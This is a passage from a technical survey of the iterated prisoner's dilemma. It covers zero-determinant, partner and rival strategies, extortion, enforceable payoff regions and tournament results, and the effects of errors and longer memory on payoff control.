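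The equalizer at P is a rival but not requiting. For example, (1/2, 0, 1/4, 0) holds Y's payoff at 1 however much X earns. ZD strategies with a slope below 1 and a baseline strictly between P and R are neither rival nor submissive, because their lines cross the diagonal at the baseline and Y's behaviour determines who earns more.

### Can a strategy be both partner and rival?

When δ is below 1, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival, however much X remembers. A partner never defects first, so X must open with cooperation. A Y who always defects then wins the first round, and X can never catch up. Tit-for-tat comes close to being both, because Y's average lead is at most 5(1 − δ), or 0.05 when δ is 0.99.

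Without discounting, the opening round no longer counts. For this case, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, describe tit-for-tat as the compromise between partners and rivals, and show that it is the only reactive strategy in both classes. Other memory-one strategies also belong to both. A nice strategy is a rival exactly when pDD = 0 and pCD + pDC ≤ 1, and every such strategy is a mixture of tit-for-tat, Grim and Repeat. Akin had already shown that all these mixtures except Repeat itself are partners. Tit-for-tat loses its advantage when players make occasional errors, because two tit-for-tat players then stop cooperating reliably.

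### Why cooperation is the best reply to extortion

Some rival strategies give Y no reason to cooperate. Against always defect, for example, Y does best by defecting. Extortion does give Y a reason, because the payoff line it enforces slopes upward, so Y can earn more only if X also earns more.

If X uses (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) without discounting, we can combine Akin's lemma with Y's payoffs to get

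πY = 21/11 − (5/11)·vCD − (10/11)·vDD.

Y defects in both outcomes on the right, and both lower Y's average. Y therefore does best by always cooperating, which gives Y an average of 21/11, or about 1.91.

This assumes that X's strategy is fixed. Wang and Lin compare the choice facing a Y who understands X's strategy to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

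### Akin's answer to extortion

Akin advises Y to use a generous partner strategy and stick with it. X would then also do best by cooperating, and both players would get 3. In *What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, he argues that X's threat to keep extorting is not credible, because X would give up the chance to earn 3.

We can test this by extending the earlier example in which a generous player and an extortioner both refuse to give in. Suppose X uses the extortionate strategy above, and Y enforces a line through (3, 3) on which X's payoff changes by s for each unit change in Y's payoff (s was 1/2 in the earlier example). The table shows the results without discounting. If X gives in, both players cooperate and get 3. If Y gives in, Y always cooperates and gets 1.91.

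| s | Y's strategy | πX | πY | X's gain from giving in | Y's gain from giving in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3) | 3.00 | 1.67 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1/4 | (1, 3/14, 1, 3/7) | 2.64 | 1.55 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1/2 | (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) | 2.20 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | (1, 1/48, 1, 1/24) | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.71 | 0.81 |
| 1 | Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.91 |

Y's strategy puts no pressure on X when s is 0, since X gets 3 anyway. As s rises, both players lose more by holding out, but X's loss grows faster and exceeds Y's when s is above 1/4. This comparison is meaningful only if the players' payoffs are in the same units, such as money. Akin warns against comparing one person's utility with another's.

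Tit-for-tat puts the most pressure on X, but it makes reconciliation harder. Once both players have defected, a tit-for-tat player will not cooperate until X does. Akin therefore recommends strategies in which pCD, pDC and pDD are all positive, so that play can return to mutual cooperation from any outcome once the opponent is willing. The strategy with s = 0.9 returns to cooperation slowly, because it cooperates after only one in 24 rounds of mutual defection.

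Y's threat also fails Akin's test of credibility. A threat is usually called credible if the player making it would want to carry it out when the other player doesn't give in. In every row of the table, Y would earn more by giving in to an X who will never change. By this standard Y's threat is no more credible than X's, so the outcome depends on which player can convince the other that they won't change strategy.

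Akin's proposal has an advantage once one player has given in. If X gives in by also switching to a partner strategy, neither player can gain by changing strategy again. But if Y gives in by always cooperating, X can raise their own payoff from 3.73 to 5 by defecting in every round. Y therefore needs a way to punish X even after accepting an unequal deal, such as the folk theorem's threat of permanent defection.

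## Can a player pick a payoff region first and then find a strategy that enforces it?

A player X can first choose a payoff region, for example one where the opponent Y's average payoff never exceeds 2, and then look for a strategy that enforces it. In most cases X only has to solve a few linear inequalities.

### A cap on Y's payoff

Without discounting, the equalizer (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) fixes πY at 2, and a strategy guarantees πY ≤ 2 if each of its four probabilities is no larger than the equalizer's corresponding probability.

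To see why, start from Y's payoff. Since the outcome shares add up to 1,

πY − 2 = vCC + 3vCD − 2vDC − vDD.

For a strategy with pCD = 0, Akin's lemma gives

vCD = pDC·vDC + pDD·vDD − (1 − pCC)·vCC.

Putting this into the first equation, we get

πY = 2 − 3·[(2/3 − pCC)·vCC + (2/3 − pDC)·vDC + (1/3 − pDD)·vDD].

If X's probabilities are no larger than the equalizer's, none of the terms in the square brackets is negative, so Y's average payoff is at most 2.

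If X's probabilities are all at least as large as the equalizer's, Y averages at least 2. Generous tit-for-tat, (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3), is an example. A similar calculation for this strategy gives πY = 3 − vDD. X cooperates at least a third of the time, so vDD is at most 2/3 and Y always averages between 7/3 and 3.

X can easily cap Y's payoff by always defecting, which holds it to at most 1. The inequalities are useful because they show how much X can cooperate without losing the cap.

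X can also use other equalizers for comparison. For any φ above 0 and up to 1/3, the strategy (1 − φ, 1 − 3φ, 2φ, φ) fixes πY at 2, and X only has to stay at or below one of them. Hao and colleagues gave conditions for any cap W in 2018. They take pCD as given and choose the φ that matches it, which leads to

- pCC ≤ 1 − (1 − pCD)(R − W)/(T − W),
- pDC ≤ (1 − pCD)(W − S)/(T − W), and
- pDD ≤ (1 − pCD)(W − P)/(T − W),

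with pCD below 1. When W = R and pCC = 1, these are the mild partner conditions.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With W = 2, the strategy (0.9, 0, 0.2, 0.1) violates the first condition, pCC ≤ 2/3, but it still caps Y's payoff at 2 because its probabilities are no larger than those of the equalizer (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Comparing a strategy with every equalizer may not reveal a cap either. The strategy (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) holds Y to 1.5, although Akin's lemma alone gives a cap of only 5/3. If X's probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, X can check whether a cap holds by computing what the eleven opponents identified by McAvoy and Nowak would earn.

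A cap on Y's long-run average may barely limit Y's payoff in a short game. The partial sums Ueda used to derive a bound for equalizers also work for caps, and show that Y's expected total can exceed W times the number of rounds by at most 1/φ points. For a strategy below (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), that is three points. Hao and colleagues, using the payoffs R = 2, S = −1, T = 3 and P = 0, give the example (0.998, 0.994, 0.01, 0.0012). It keeps Y's long-run average between 0.5 and 1.5, but X hardly ever switches moves. If X opens with cooperation and Y always defects, X cooperates for about 167 rounds on average before first defecting, which puts Y about 250 points above the cap.

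### Adding more boundaries

The same comparison works for sloping boundaries. A zero-determinant (ZD) player switches moves with a probability proportional to how far the last outcome's payoff point is from the line. If X is no more likely to cooperate than the ZD player after every outcome, the payoffs stay on or below the line, and if X is at least as likely to cooperate after every outcome, they stay on or above it. X can combine an upper boundary with a lower one and use a different constant of proportionality, φ, for each.

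For example, suppose X wants the payoffs to stay between two lines that meet at (3, 3), an upper one with slope 1/2 and a lower one with slope 3/4. The point (0, 5) lies 3.5 above the upper line, while (5, 0) lies 4 below it and (1, 1) lies 1 below it. For the lower line, these distances are 4.25, 4.5 and 0.5. X therefore needs pCC = 1 and

- 1 − 4.25ψ ≤ pCD ≤ 1 − 3.5φ,
- 4.5ψ ≤ pDC ≤ 4φ, and
- 0.5ψ ≤ pDD ≤ φ

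for some positive φ and ψ. With φ = 1/4 and ψ = 2/9, the strategy (1, 0.1, 1, 0.2) satisfies all of them. Against it, an opponent who always defects averages about 1.73 and leaves X with 0.82, a point between the two lines. Y does best by cooperating in every round.

Hao and colleagues allow any number of boundaries, each with a baseline from P to R and a slope above 0 and at most 1. Because they make φ depend on pCD, each boundary becomes a set of linear inequalities in X's four probabilities. X can then find a strategy by linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems.

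They call a region feasible if it meets both the left edge of the payoff map, from (P, P) to (S, T), and the right edge, from (R, R) to (T, S). Every enforceable region must be feasible, because the payoffs fall on the left edge when Y always defects and on the right edge when Y always cooperates.

They group the resulting strategies by the kind of boundary:

- "Selfish" strategies keep the payoffs below a line through (P, P).
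- "Altruist" strategies keep the payoffs above a line through (R, R).
- "Contingent" strategies use a baseline between P and R, so Y's behaviour determines who earns more.
- "Cooperation-enforcing" strategies have pCC = 1 and keep the payoffs below a line through (R, R) with a positive slope. Without discounting, these are the partner strategies.

### The 2018 tournament

Hao and colleagues tested four of their strategies in a round-robin tournament modelled on Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament. Each of the 23 entrants played every entrant, including itself, for 200 rounds. They repeated the tournament 1,000 times and averaged the results. With their payoffs, mutual cooperation earns 2 per round and mutual defection earns 0.

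| Entrant | X's strategy | Region it enforces | Average payoff | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist_G | (1, 2/15, 1, 1/3) | Between lines of slope 1/2 and 3/4 through (R, R) | 1.66 | 0 |
| Generous-2 | (1, 2/7, 1, 2/7) | Line of slope 1/2 through (R, R) | 1.60 | 0 |
| Altruist_TFT | (1, 0.182, 1, 0) | X never earns more than Y | 1.52 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Equal payoffs | 1.44 | 0 |
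| Selfish_TFT | (1, 0.1, 0.75, 0) | X never earns less than Y | 1.33 | 1 |
| Selfish_G | (5/7, 0, 13/15, 0) | Between lines of slope 1/2 and 3/4 through (P, P) | 0.64 | 15 |
| Always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Bottom edge of the map | 0.45 | 20 |
| Extort-2 | (6/7, 1/2, 5/14, 0) | Line of slope 1/2 through (P, P) | 0.45 | 19 |

Altruist_G came first, ahead of the generous ZD strategy that had won the 2012 tournament. It is a looser version of that strategy that forgives exploitation less often (2/15 instead of 2/7) but returns to cooperation slightly more often after mutual defection (1/3 instead of 2/7). Altruist_G beat none of its opponents, while the two entrants with the most wins had the lowest average payoffs.

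The experiment shows that X can give up the exact line without lowering its payoff, but it is weak evidence that Altruist_G is better than Generous-2. The difference is only 0.06 points per round, and the ranking depends on which other strategies take part, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge.

### A test against a learning program

Hao and colleagues also simulated games in which X used one of four fixed strategies against an opponent, Y, that they described as human-like. Y was a reinforcement-learning program that estimated the value of cooperating and defecting after each outcome and updated these estimates every round.

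When X played (1, 0.2, 0.8, 0), the two players earned almost the same throughout. With (1, 0.1, 0.6, 0), X was far ahead for a long time before both settled into mutual cooperation. With (0.3, 0, 1, 0), the game converged to an average of 1 for each player, which they can reach by taking turns exploiting each other. X chose this strategy to make that outcome Y's best option. With (5/7, 0, 1, 0), Y's attempts to earn more raised X's payoff more than Y's own. If Y always cooperates against this strategy, X averages 2.22 and Y averages 1.33.

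In each case, the learner ended up at the point in X's region where the learner's own payoff was highest. But there were only four simulations, all using the same learning method. Mirani and McAvoy found that a learner who makes small improvements can get stuck before reaching its best reply when X's strategy is not ZD, so a well-designed region does not guarantee the intended result.

### Constraints that hold on average

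In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Nikos Dimou and Alex McAvoy study a more general problem and include games with discounting. X chooses a function f that assigns a number to each outcome, and wants the discounted average of f to be zero against every Y. For example, X needs an equalizer if f is Y's payoff minus 2, and a strategy that gives both players the same payoff if f is Y's payoff minus X's.

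The average is an expected value, so the relation need not hold in any single game. With δ = 4/5, one game in five ends after the first round. Y's payoff in such a game is 0, 1, 3 or 5, even against an equalizer that fixes πY at 2.

X can keep the average at zero by correcting each round's deviation in the next round. Suppose we can assign a number ψ to each of X's moves such that, after every outcome,

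f = ψ(X's move) − δ·E[ψ(X's next move)] − (1 − δ)·E[ψ(X's opening move)],

where E stands for the expected value. If we multiply by each round's weight and add up all the rounds, the ψ terms cancel, as in Akin's lemma, and the average of f is zero. This is the next-round correction condition.

For the equalizer (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) without discounting, ψ(C) = 3 and ψ(D) = 0. After CC, Y has earned 1 more than the target, and X's chance of cooperating falls from 1 to 2/3, which lowers the expected ψ by 1. After DC, Y has earned 2 less than the target, and X's chance of cooperating rises from 0 to 2/3, which raises the expected ψ by 2.

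McAvoy and Hauert had shown that this condition is sufficient, but it is not necessary, because a player who tosses a fair coin in every round enforces a line without correcting anything. Dimou and McAvoy therefore apply the condition to X's probability of cooperating instead of X's move. In this form, it is necessary and sufficient for reactive learning strategies, in which X adjusts that probability after each of Y's moves.

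### Which constraints are possible?

To find out whether any strategy can enforce f = 0 on average, X only has to look at a single round. Two numbers matter:

- The lowest ceiling is the smallest value below which X can keep f, whatever Y does.
- The highest floor is the largest value above which X can keep f, whatever Y does.

X may randomize in both cases. Dimou and McAvoy prove that X can enforce f = 0 for some δ up to and including 1 exactly when zero lies between the lowest ceiling and the highest floor, a range they call the interval of enforceability. X then has one way of playing that pushes f down and another that pushes it up, and can switch between them as needed.

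Let f be Y's payoff minus 2. X can keep f at or below −1 by defecting and at or above 1 by cooperating. Since 0 lies between these bounds, X can hold f at 0, which fixes πY at 2. X cannot fix its own payoff, with a ZD strategy or with a longer memory, because the lowest ceiling it can put on that payoff is 3 and the highest floor is 1.

In *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, Ueda (2022) found the corresponding test for ZD strategies in games without discounting. X needs one move that keeps the chosen combination of payoffs at or below zero and another that keeps it at or above zero. Dimou and McAvoy's test also covers randomized moves, discounted games and strategies with any amount of memory.

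A one-sided constraint is easier. X can keep the average of f at or below zero exactly when X has a single way of playing that does so in every round. If X has none, Y can respond to each of X's choices with a move that makes f positive. Liu and colleagues found strategies that hold Y's payoff below a given value or keep X ahead of Y in a game where players lose payoff when they act against their convictions. But in that game, a player who defects out of conviction in every round already holds Y to at most P and never earns less than Y. So a one-sided guarantee is valuable mainly if it also allows cooperation.

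### How long the game must be

The interval test does not determine which values of δ are high enough. Let σ⁺ be the way of playing that keeps f at or above zero, and let m⁺ and M⁺ be the smallest and largest values f can take when X uses it. Define σ⁻, m⁻ and M⁻ in the same way for the play that keeps f at or below zero. The smallest possible δ is

δ = 1 − (m⁺ − M⁻) / max(M⁺ − M⁻, m⁺ − m⁻),

where X chooses σ⁺ and σ⁻ to make the result as small as possible. The numerator is the gap that X can guarantee between the two ways of playing, and the denominator also includes the variation that Y can cause. If Y can cause large deviations and X can only correct them slowly, the game has to last longer.

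For an equalizer at 2, f is 1 or 3 when X cooperates and −2 or −1 when X defects. The formula gives 1 − 2/4 = 1/2, the threshold from the earlier section. The only exception to the formula is a constraint that X can enforce at any δ by playing the same way in every round.

Randomizing can lower the minimum δ. In one of Dimou and McAvoy's examples, f is 4 or 1 when X plays the first of two moves and −1 or 0 when X plays the second. If X switches between the two pure moves, δ must be at least 3/4. If X uses a fair coin toss between them as σ⁺ and the second move as σ⁻, 2/3 is enough. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, X might benefit from randomizing only when the line's slope is between −2/3 and −1/4, which is also the range of slopes X can enforce by cooperating with the same probability in every round.

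In *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, Ichinose and Masuda (2017) found that a memory-one strategy in a discounted game enforces a line exactly when it is a ZD strategy or one of these unconditional strategies.

### Why a longer memory does not help X

Dimou and McAvoy's main theorem, mentioned earlier for linear relations, holds for every constraint f = 0. If X can enforce such a constraint with a longer memory, X can also enforce it with a two-point reactive learning strategy, which mixes between two fixed ways of playing a round.

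The proof begins with a strategy that may use the whole history. Because only expected values matter, X can average over X's own past moves and react only to Y's. After each history, the balance is the discounted total that f must add up to over the rest of the game. It is bounded because f is bounded and later rounds count for less. Dimou and McAvoy take σ⁺ and σ⁻ from X's play after histories in which the balance is close to its highest and lowest possible values. Any other balance corresponds to some mixture of the two, so a single probability can replace the entire history.

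For example, suppose that δ = 4/5 and X wants to fix πY at 2. X's two ways of playing are cooperating and defecting, and X starts by cooperating with probability σ = 1/2. After Y cooperates, σ becomes 0.125 + 0.875σ, and after Y defects, it becomes 0.75σ. If Y always defects, X's probabilities of cooperating are 0.5, 0.375, 0.281 and so on, and Y's discounted average is exactly 2. If Y always cooperates, σ rises towards 1, and Y again averages 2.

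X can use an even simpler strategy when f is the sum of one term that depends on X's move and another that depends on Y's. X then only has to react to Y's last move, and the smallest δ is the range of Y's term divided by the range of X's. With the payoffs that Hao and colleagues used, every linear relation has this form, and a line with slope χ between 0 and 1 needs

δ ≥ (1 + 3χ)/(3 + χ).

An equalizer needs δ of at least 1/3, and Extort-2 and Generous-2 need at least 5/7.

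The theorem also makes it practical to search for strategies. In a game with two moves per player, a strategy that depends on the last five rounds has 1,024 separate probabilities, while a two-point strategy needs at most five numbers. Dimou and McAvoy show that linear programming can test whether a constraint is enforceable, find the smallest δ and construct the strategy, all in time that grows polynomially with the number of moves.

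*Payoff Control in Repeated Games* (2021) describes another algorithm, which uses linear algebra to search for overlap between the constraints a player can impose and the combinations of the players' payoffs. It also works for alliances of several players.

### Why equal payoffs need an endless game

Let f be Y's payoff minus X's. Swapping the players reverses the sign of f, so neither player has an advantage in the one-round game where X tries to maximize f and Y to minimize it. X can therefore guarantee neither a positive f nor a negative one, and the interval of enforceability contains only zero. In the formula for δ, the guaranteed gap m⁺ − M⁻ is zero, so the smallest δ is 1. The only exception is a game in which X can make the payoffs equal by playing the same way in every round.

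In the prisoner's dilemma, if X opens with cooperation and Y always defects, X can never catch up, which is also why no partner can be a rival when δ is below 1. If X opens with defection and Y always cooperates, X gets ahead. Even if X then cooperates, Y does too, so the gap remains. A gap of five points has no effect on the average only if the game is endless.

The same argument applies to the sum of the payoffs, which does not change when the players swap roles. Without discounting, X can fix πX + πY only at 5, for example with (2/3, 1, 0, 1). With discounting, X cannot fix the sum at any value.

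### From a line to a region

The function f does not have to be a combination of the two payoffs. Dimou and McAvoy give an example with the standard payoffs and δ = 0.95. They start with the generous line πY − 3 = (πX − 3)/2. For this line, f is 2πY − πX − 3, which equals 0 after CC, 7 after CD, −8 after DC and −2 after DD. They then multiply the negative values by a positive number ℓ. If X makes the average of the new function zero, the average payoffs satisfy

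2πY − πX − 3 = (ℓ − 1)(8vDC + 2vDD).

When ℓ = 1, the payoffs lie on the line. When ℓ = 1.2, they lie on or above it, and when ℓ = 0.8, on or below it. In the last two cases, they fill a two-dimensional region, because Y can still vary vDC and vDD. In all three cases, Y does best by cooperating, which gives both players 3.

Without discounting, X can do this with (1, 0.3, 0.8ℓ, 0.2ℓ). Here ℓ scales X's probabilities of cooperating after it has defected, so this is another case of raising or lowering a ZD strategy's probabilities. In Akin's decomposition, the coefficient η for this strategy is 0.35(ℓ − 1), which is zero only when ℓ = 1. Akin's lemma can also be read as a constraint of this general kind, with f = g − p.

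### Which regions can X guarantee?

In the standard prisoner's dilemma without discounting, X can keep the payoffs inside a given region exactly when the region contains a straight segment from the left edge of the payoff map to the right edge. The segment is necessary because Y can produce every point on one by always defecting, always cooperating, or choosing at random between the two before the game. It is sufficient because any line that meets both edges separates the two outcomes in which X cooperates from the two in which X defects, so some strategy enforces it. The feasibility requirement of Hao and colleagues is therefore also sufficient for convex regions, such as those with linear boundaries.

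With discounting, a region can be enforceable even if it contains no enforceable line. If δ = 4/5 and X plays tit-for-tat but opens with defection, the discounted lemma implies that πX − πY equals the share of rounds in which Y cooperates, so it lies between 0 and 1. Every segment from the left edge to the right edge of this strip has a slope of at least 7/12. X would need δ of at least 9/11 (about 0.82) to enforce such a line.

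X may also want to enforce an exact region, one in which Y can reach every point. Without discounting, the eleven opponents determine this region for a given memory-one strategy. But this does not show which polygons a memory-one strategy can produce, and no similar method is known for most discounted games. Dimou and McAvoy also leave open which constraints are possible when both players try to enforce one at once.

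## What changes when players make errors or remember more rounds?

The results so far assume that X always makes the intended move and always sees what Y did. If X occasionally makes the wrong move, X can no longer guarantee that it won't defect first, and two players using a partner strategy such as tit-for-tat can get stuck retaliating against each other for many rounds. A longer memory helps them tell a mistake from a deliberate defection.

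### Errors of execution

A player makes an execution error by defecting when they meant to cooperate, or the reverse. Suppose that this happens to X with probability ε in each round, where ε is below 1/2. If X's strategy calls for cooperation with probability p, X actually cooperates with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p,

which always lies between ε and 1 − ε. Tit-for-tat, for example, becomes (1 − ε, ε, 1 − ε, ε). Since X sometimes defects after mutual cooperation, no strategy is nice any more. No strategy is a rival either, because a Y who always defects gains whenever X cooperates by accident. Even if X means to defect in every round, this Y stays ahead by 5ε per round.

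X's actual behaviour is still a memory-one strategy, so Akin's lemma applies to the squeezed probabilities, written here with a prime. If X intends to use a nice strategy, repeating the partner calculation with the standard payoffs gives

(1 − p′CD)(πY − 3) = −A′·vDC − B′·vDD − 2ε·vCC,

where A′ = (1 − 2ε)A + ε and B′ = (1 − 2ε)B. If A and B were positive before the squeeze, A′ and B′ are positive after it. So against an error-prone partner, Y still cannot average 3 or more.

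But Y may no longer get close to 3 by cooperating. If Y always cooperates, X defects in a share ε/(ε + p′DC) of the rounds. Against tit-for-tat this share is ε, and Y averages 3 − 3ε. Against Grim it is one half, however small ε is, because X switches to defection and back to cooperation with the same probability, ε. Y then averages only 1.5.

X can still hold the payoffs exactly on a line if the zero-determinant (ZD) strategy for that line has all four probabilities between ε and 1 − ε. Extortionate strategies need pDD = 0, and generous and fair ones need pCC = 1, so X cannot enforce their payoff relations exactly. X can still use equalizers, but with ε = 0.1 they can fix Y's payoff only at values from 1.4 to 2.7, instead of from 1 to 3. To fix it at 2, X can aim for (0.75, 0, 0.625, 0.25), which the errors turn into the equalizer (0.7, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3).

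### Errors of perception

A player makes a perception error when they misread the other's move. The two players then remember the round differently, and neither knows it. If X misreads Y's move with probability m, X's response to each true outcome is a mixture of two entries of X's strategy.

| True outcome | Chance that X cooperates next, execution errors | Chance that X cooperates next, perception errors |
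|---|---|---|
| CC | ε + (1 − 2ε)pCC | (1 − m)pCC + m·pCD |
| CD | ε + (1 − 2ε)pCD | (1 − m)pCD + m·pCC |
| DC | ε + (1 − 2ε)pDC | (1 − m)pDC + m·pDD |
| DD | ε + (1 − 2ε)pDD | (1 − m)pDD + m·pDC |

The two columns agree for tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift when m = ε, but not for Grim. A Grim player who misreads a cooperative move defects forever, whereas one who makes execution errors sometimes cooperates by accident.

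Most proofs about payoff control with errors concern errors of perception. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2014) uses a standard model in which a player's payoff in each round depends on their own move and what they observed, so the payoff does not reveal the other's true move. It proves that X can still enforce linear relations between the average payoffs, but can no longer extort and be sure of staying ahead. To enforce a line through (1, 1), X must never cooperate after mutual defection (DD). Since X sometimes mistakes DD for DC, X must never cooperate after DC either. But a ZD player must sometimes cooperate after DC, or the payoffs leave the line.

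X can extort only from a higher baseline, which Hao and colleagues call weak extortion. Suppose the expected payoffs are standard, m is 0.1, and X wants to gain three times as much as Y above the baseline. The baseline must then be at least 1.44. At that baseline, X averages about 3.57 and Y about 2.15 if Y always cooperates. If Y always defects, X averages 0.93, less than Y's 1.27.

Hao and colleagues left open whether generous strategies survive this kind of noise. By the same argument, X cannot enforce a line through the mutual-cooperation payoff point. To do so, X would have to cooperate after every true CC, and therefore after every round that looks like CD, so Y could exploit X indefinitely.

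Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, proved that ZD strategies and unconditional strategies are the only memory-one strategies that enforce a line when players misread each other. Tit-for-tat generally doesn't enforce a line under these errors. It still does for certain payoffs, such as T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5, but the slope falls from 1 without errors to 0.58 with m = 0.1 and 0.07 with m = 0.2. At m = 0.2, a player who uses tit-for-tat to equalize the payoffs therefore almost fixes Y's payoff instead.

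With discounting as well, X needs a longer game. Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose (2021), in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors*, derived the exact thresholds. When the expected payoffs are the standard ones, equalizers exist only if m is below 2/7 and

δ ≥ 2/(4 − 7m).

The minimum δ rises from 1/2 without errors to 0.61 at m = 0.1 and 0.77 at m = 0.2. X can fix Y's payoff at values from (1 − m)/(1 − 2m) to (3 − 8m)/(1 − 2m), or from about 1.13 to 2.75 at m = 0.1.

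### Recovering from one mistake

Suppose that two players with the same strategy are cooperating, and one of them defects by mistake. Akin computes how long they need on average to return to mutual cooperation. Let T(z) be the expected number of rounds from outcome z. Then

T(z) = 1 + Σ (chance of moving from z to z′) · T(z′),

where the sum runs over the three outcomes other than CC.

Suppose both players use generous tit-for-tat with forgiveness f. After CD, Y always cooperates and X cooperates with probability f, so the next outcome is CC with probability f and DC otherwise. By symmetry, DC has the same expected recovery time T as CD, so T = 1 + (1 − f)T, which gives T = 1/f. Win-stay lose-shift players both defect after CD or DC and then both cooperate, so they recover in exactly two rounds. The last column of the table gives each player's average payoff when both make execution errors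 in 1% of rounds.

| Strategy of both players | Rounds to recover | Average payoff at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Never, without another mistake | 2.25 |
| Grim | Never, without another mistake | 1.04 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, f = 0.1 | 10 | 2.91 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, f = 1/3 | 3 | 2.97 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2 | 2.95 |

Win-stay lose-shift players recover fastest but lose more points than the more forgiving of the two generous pairs. A win-stay lose-shift pair loses 1 point in its lopsided round and 4 in its round of mutual defection. The generous pair has three lopsided rounds on average and loses 1 point in each.

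Errors also remove the payoff tie that made win-stay lose-shift a mild partner. With the standard payoffs and 1% errors on both sides, a Y who always defects against it averages 2.985, more than the 2.951 Y would average by also playing win-stay lose-shift.

Generous ZD players with steeper slopes put more pressure on an opponent who will not cooperate, as the comparison with extortioners showed, but they reconcile more slowly after an accident. The fastest strategy that enforces slope χ has pDC = 1 and pCD = (1 − χ)/(3 + 2χ), so two such players need (3 + 2χ)/(1 − χ) rounds to recover. That is 3 rounds at slope 0, 8 at slope 1/2 and 48 at slope 0.9.

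Akin also considers a Y who occasionally defects on purpose, hoping X will mistake it for an accident. Y does not gain from this against a partner strategy, because the partner conditions apply equally to accidental and deliberate defections.

### Akin's lemma with a longer memory

A player who remembers n rounds can react to 4ⁿ different histories, 16 of them when n = 2 and 64 when n = 3. The lemma carries over to this case. Let v now stand for the long-run shares of the possible n-round histories, and let Repeat-k be the strategy of making one's own move from k rounds ago again. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* proves that if X uses a memory-n strategy p, then for every k from 1 to n,

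v·(p − Repeat-k) = 0.

Both terms measure how often X cooperates. The first averages X's responses over all histories, and the second averages X's action k rounds ago over the same histories. In the long run the two must be equal.

The lemma gives X a new family of ZD strategies that react to payoffs from further back. For example, X can play delayed tit-for-tat, copying the move Y made k rounds ago. When there is no discounting, this enforces πX = πY. If X also cooperates in the first k rounds, the strategy is a partner, for the same reason as ordinary tit-for-tat.

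A delay reduces the harm from one mistake but does not eliminate it. With k = 2, the odd and even rounds form two separate games of tit-for-tat. A single mistake disrupts only one of them, so the players average 2.75 instead of the 2.5 under ordinary tit-for-tat. But if mistakes keep happening, the average in each game drifts to 2.25, the same as in ordinary tit-for-tat.

### Partners who look back two or three rounds

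*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* works out which reactive strategies support full cooperation in a Nash equilibrium. (The paper calls them partners, but in the terms used here they are mild partners.) The conditions are simplest in the donation game, where a player can pay a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. Write qCD for X's probability of cooperating if Y cooperated two rounds ago and defected in the last round, and so on. A nice strategy that looks back two rounds is a mild partner exactly when

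(qCD + qDC)/2 ≤ 1 − c/(2b) and qDD ≤ 1 − c/b.

X's strategy only has to be checked against simple behaviour by Y. X ignores X's own past moves, so Y gains nothing by tracking them. The paper proves that Y always has a best reply that depends only on Y's own last n moves and never randomizes. Such a Y ends up repeating a fixed cycle of moves. If Y defects in a share d of the rounds in this cycle, Y's average payoff is b times X's rate of cooperation, minus c(1 − d). This is at most b − c exactly when X cooperates in a share of at most 1 − d·c/b of the rounds.

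For strategies that look back two rounds, it is enough to test always defect and alternation. For three rounds there are five cycles to test. The last column gives the limits for b = 2 and c = 1.

| Y's cycle | Share of defections | X may cooperate in at most |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1/2 of rounds |
| CD | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| CCD | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| CCDD | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| CDD | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Tit-for-two-tats, under which X defects only after two defections in a row, fails the test. If Y alternates between cooperating and defecting, X never punishes Y, who averages 1.5 in this game, compared with 1 for always cooperating.

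Under these conditions, if Y defects once and saves c, X has to cooperate c/b fewer times on average in return, either in one round or spread over several. A "counting" strategy, which reacts only to how often Y cooperated in the last n rounds, is a mild partner for any n if X's chance of cooperating falls by at least c/(nb) for each defection that X remembers.

Spreading the punishment does not reduce the number of defections a mistake causes. If two players both punish exactly as much as the counting rule requires, each defection leads to c/b further defections on average, so one mistake causes b/(b − c) defections in all, for any n. This fits the paper's evolutionary simulations, in which a longer memory raised cooperation only when players also considered the order of the moves.

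In the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, the order of the co-player's past moves matters even for the equilibrium conditions. If X remembers two rounds, it must satisfy five inequalities, including qCD + qDC ≤ 4/3 and 3qCD + 4qDC ≤ 5. The first requires X's probabilities of defecting in the two rounds after an isolated defection to sum to at least 2/3, the same minimum as for generous tit-for-tat.

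### Relations between consecutive rounds

The theorem that a longer memory adds nothing to exact enforcement applies to averages of single-round quantities. A player who remembers two rounds can also control how one round relates to the next. *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (Ueda, 2020) constructs strategies that enforce a linear equation among averages of quantities such as X's current payoff times Y's payoff in the previous round.

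Extended tit-for-tat guarantees that the average of (X's payoff − Y's payoff) × (5 + Y's lead in the previous round) is zero. Since Y's lead in a single round is 5, 0 or −5, rounds after Y exploits X count double, and rounds after X exploits Y do not count. *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* generalizes this interpretation by showing that a player with a longer memory can control the average payoffs over only those rounds that follow chosen histories.

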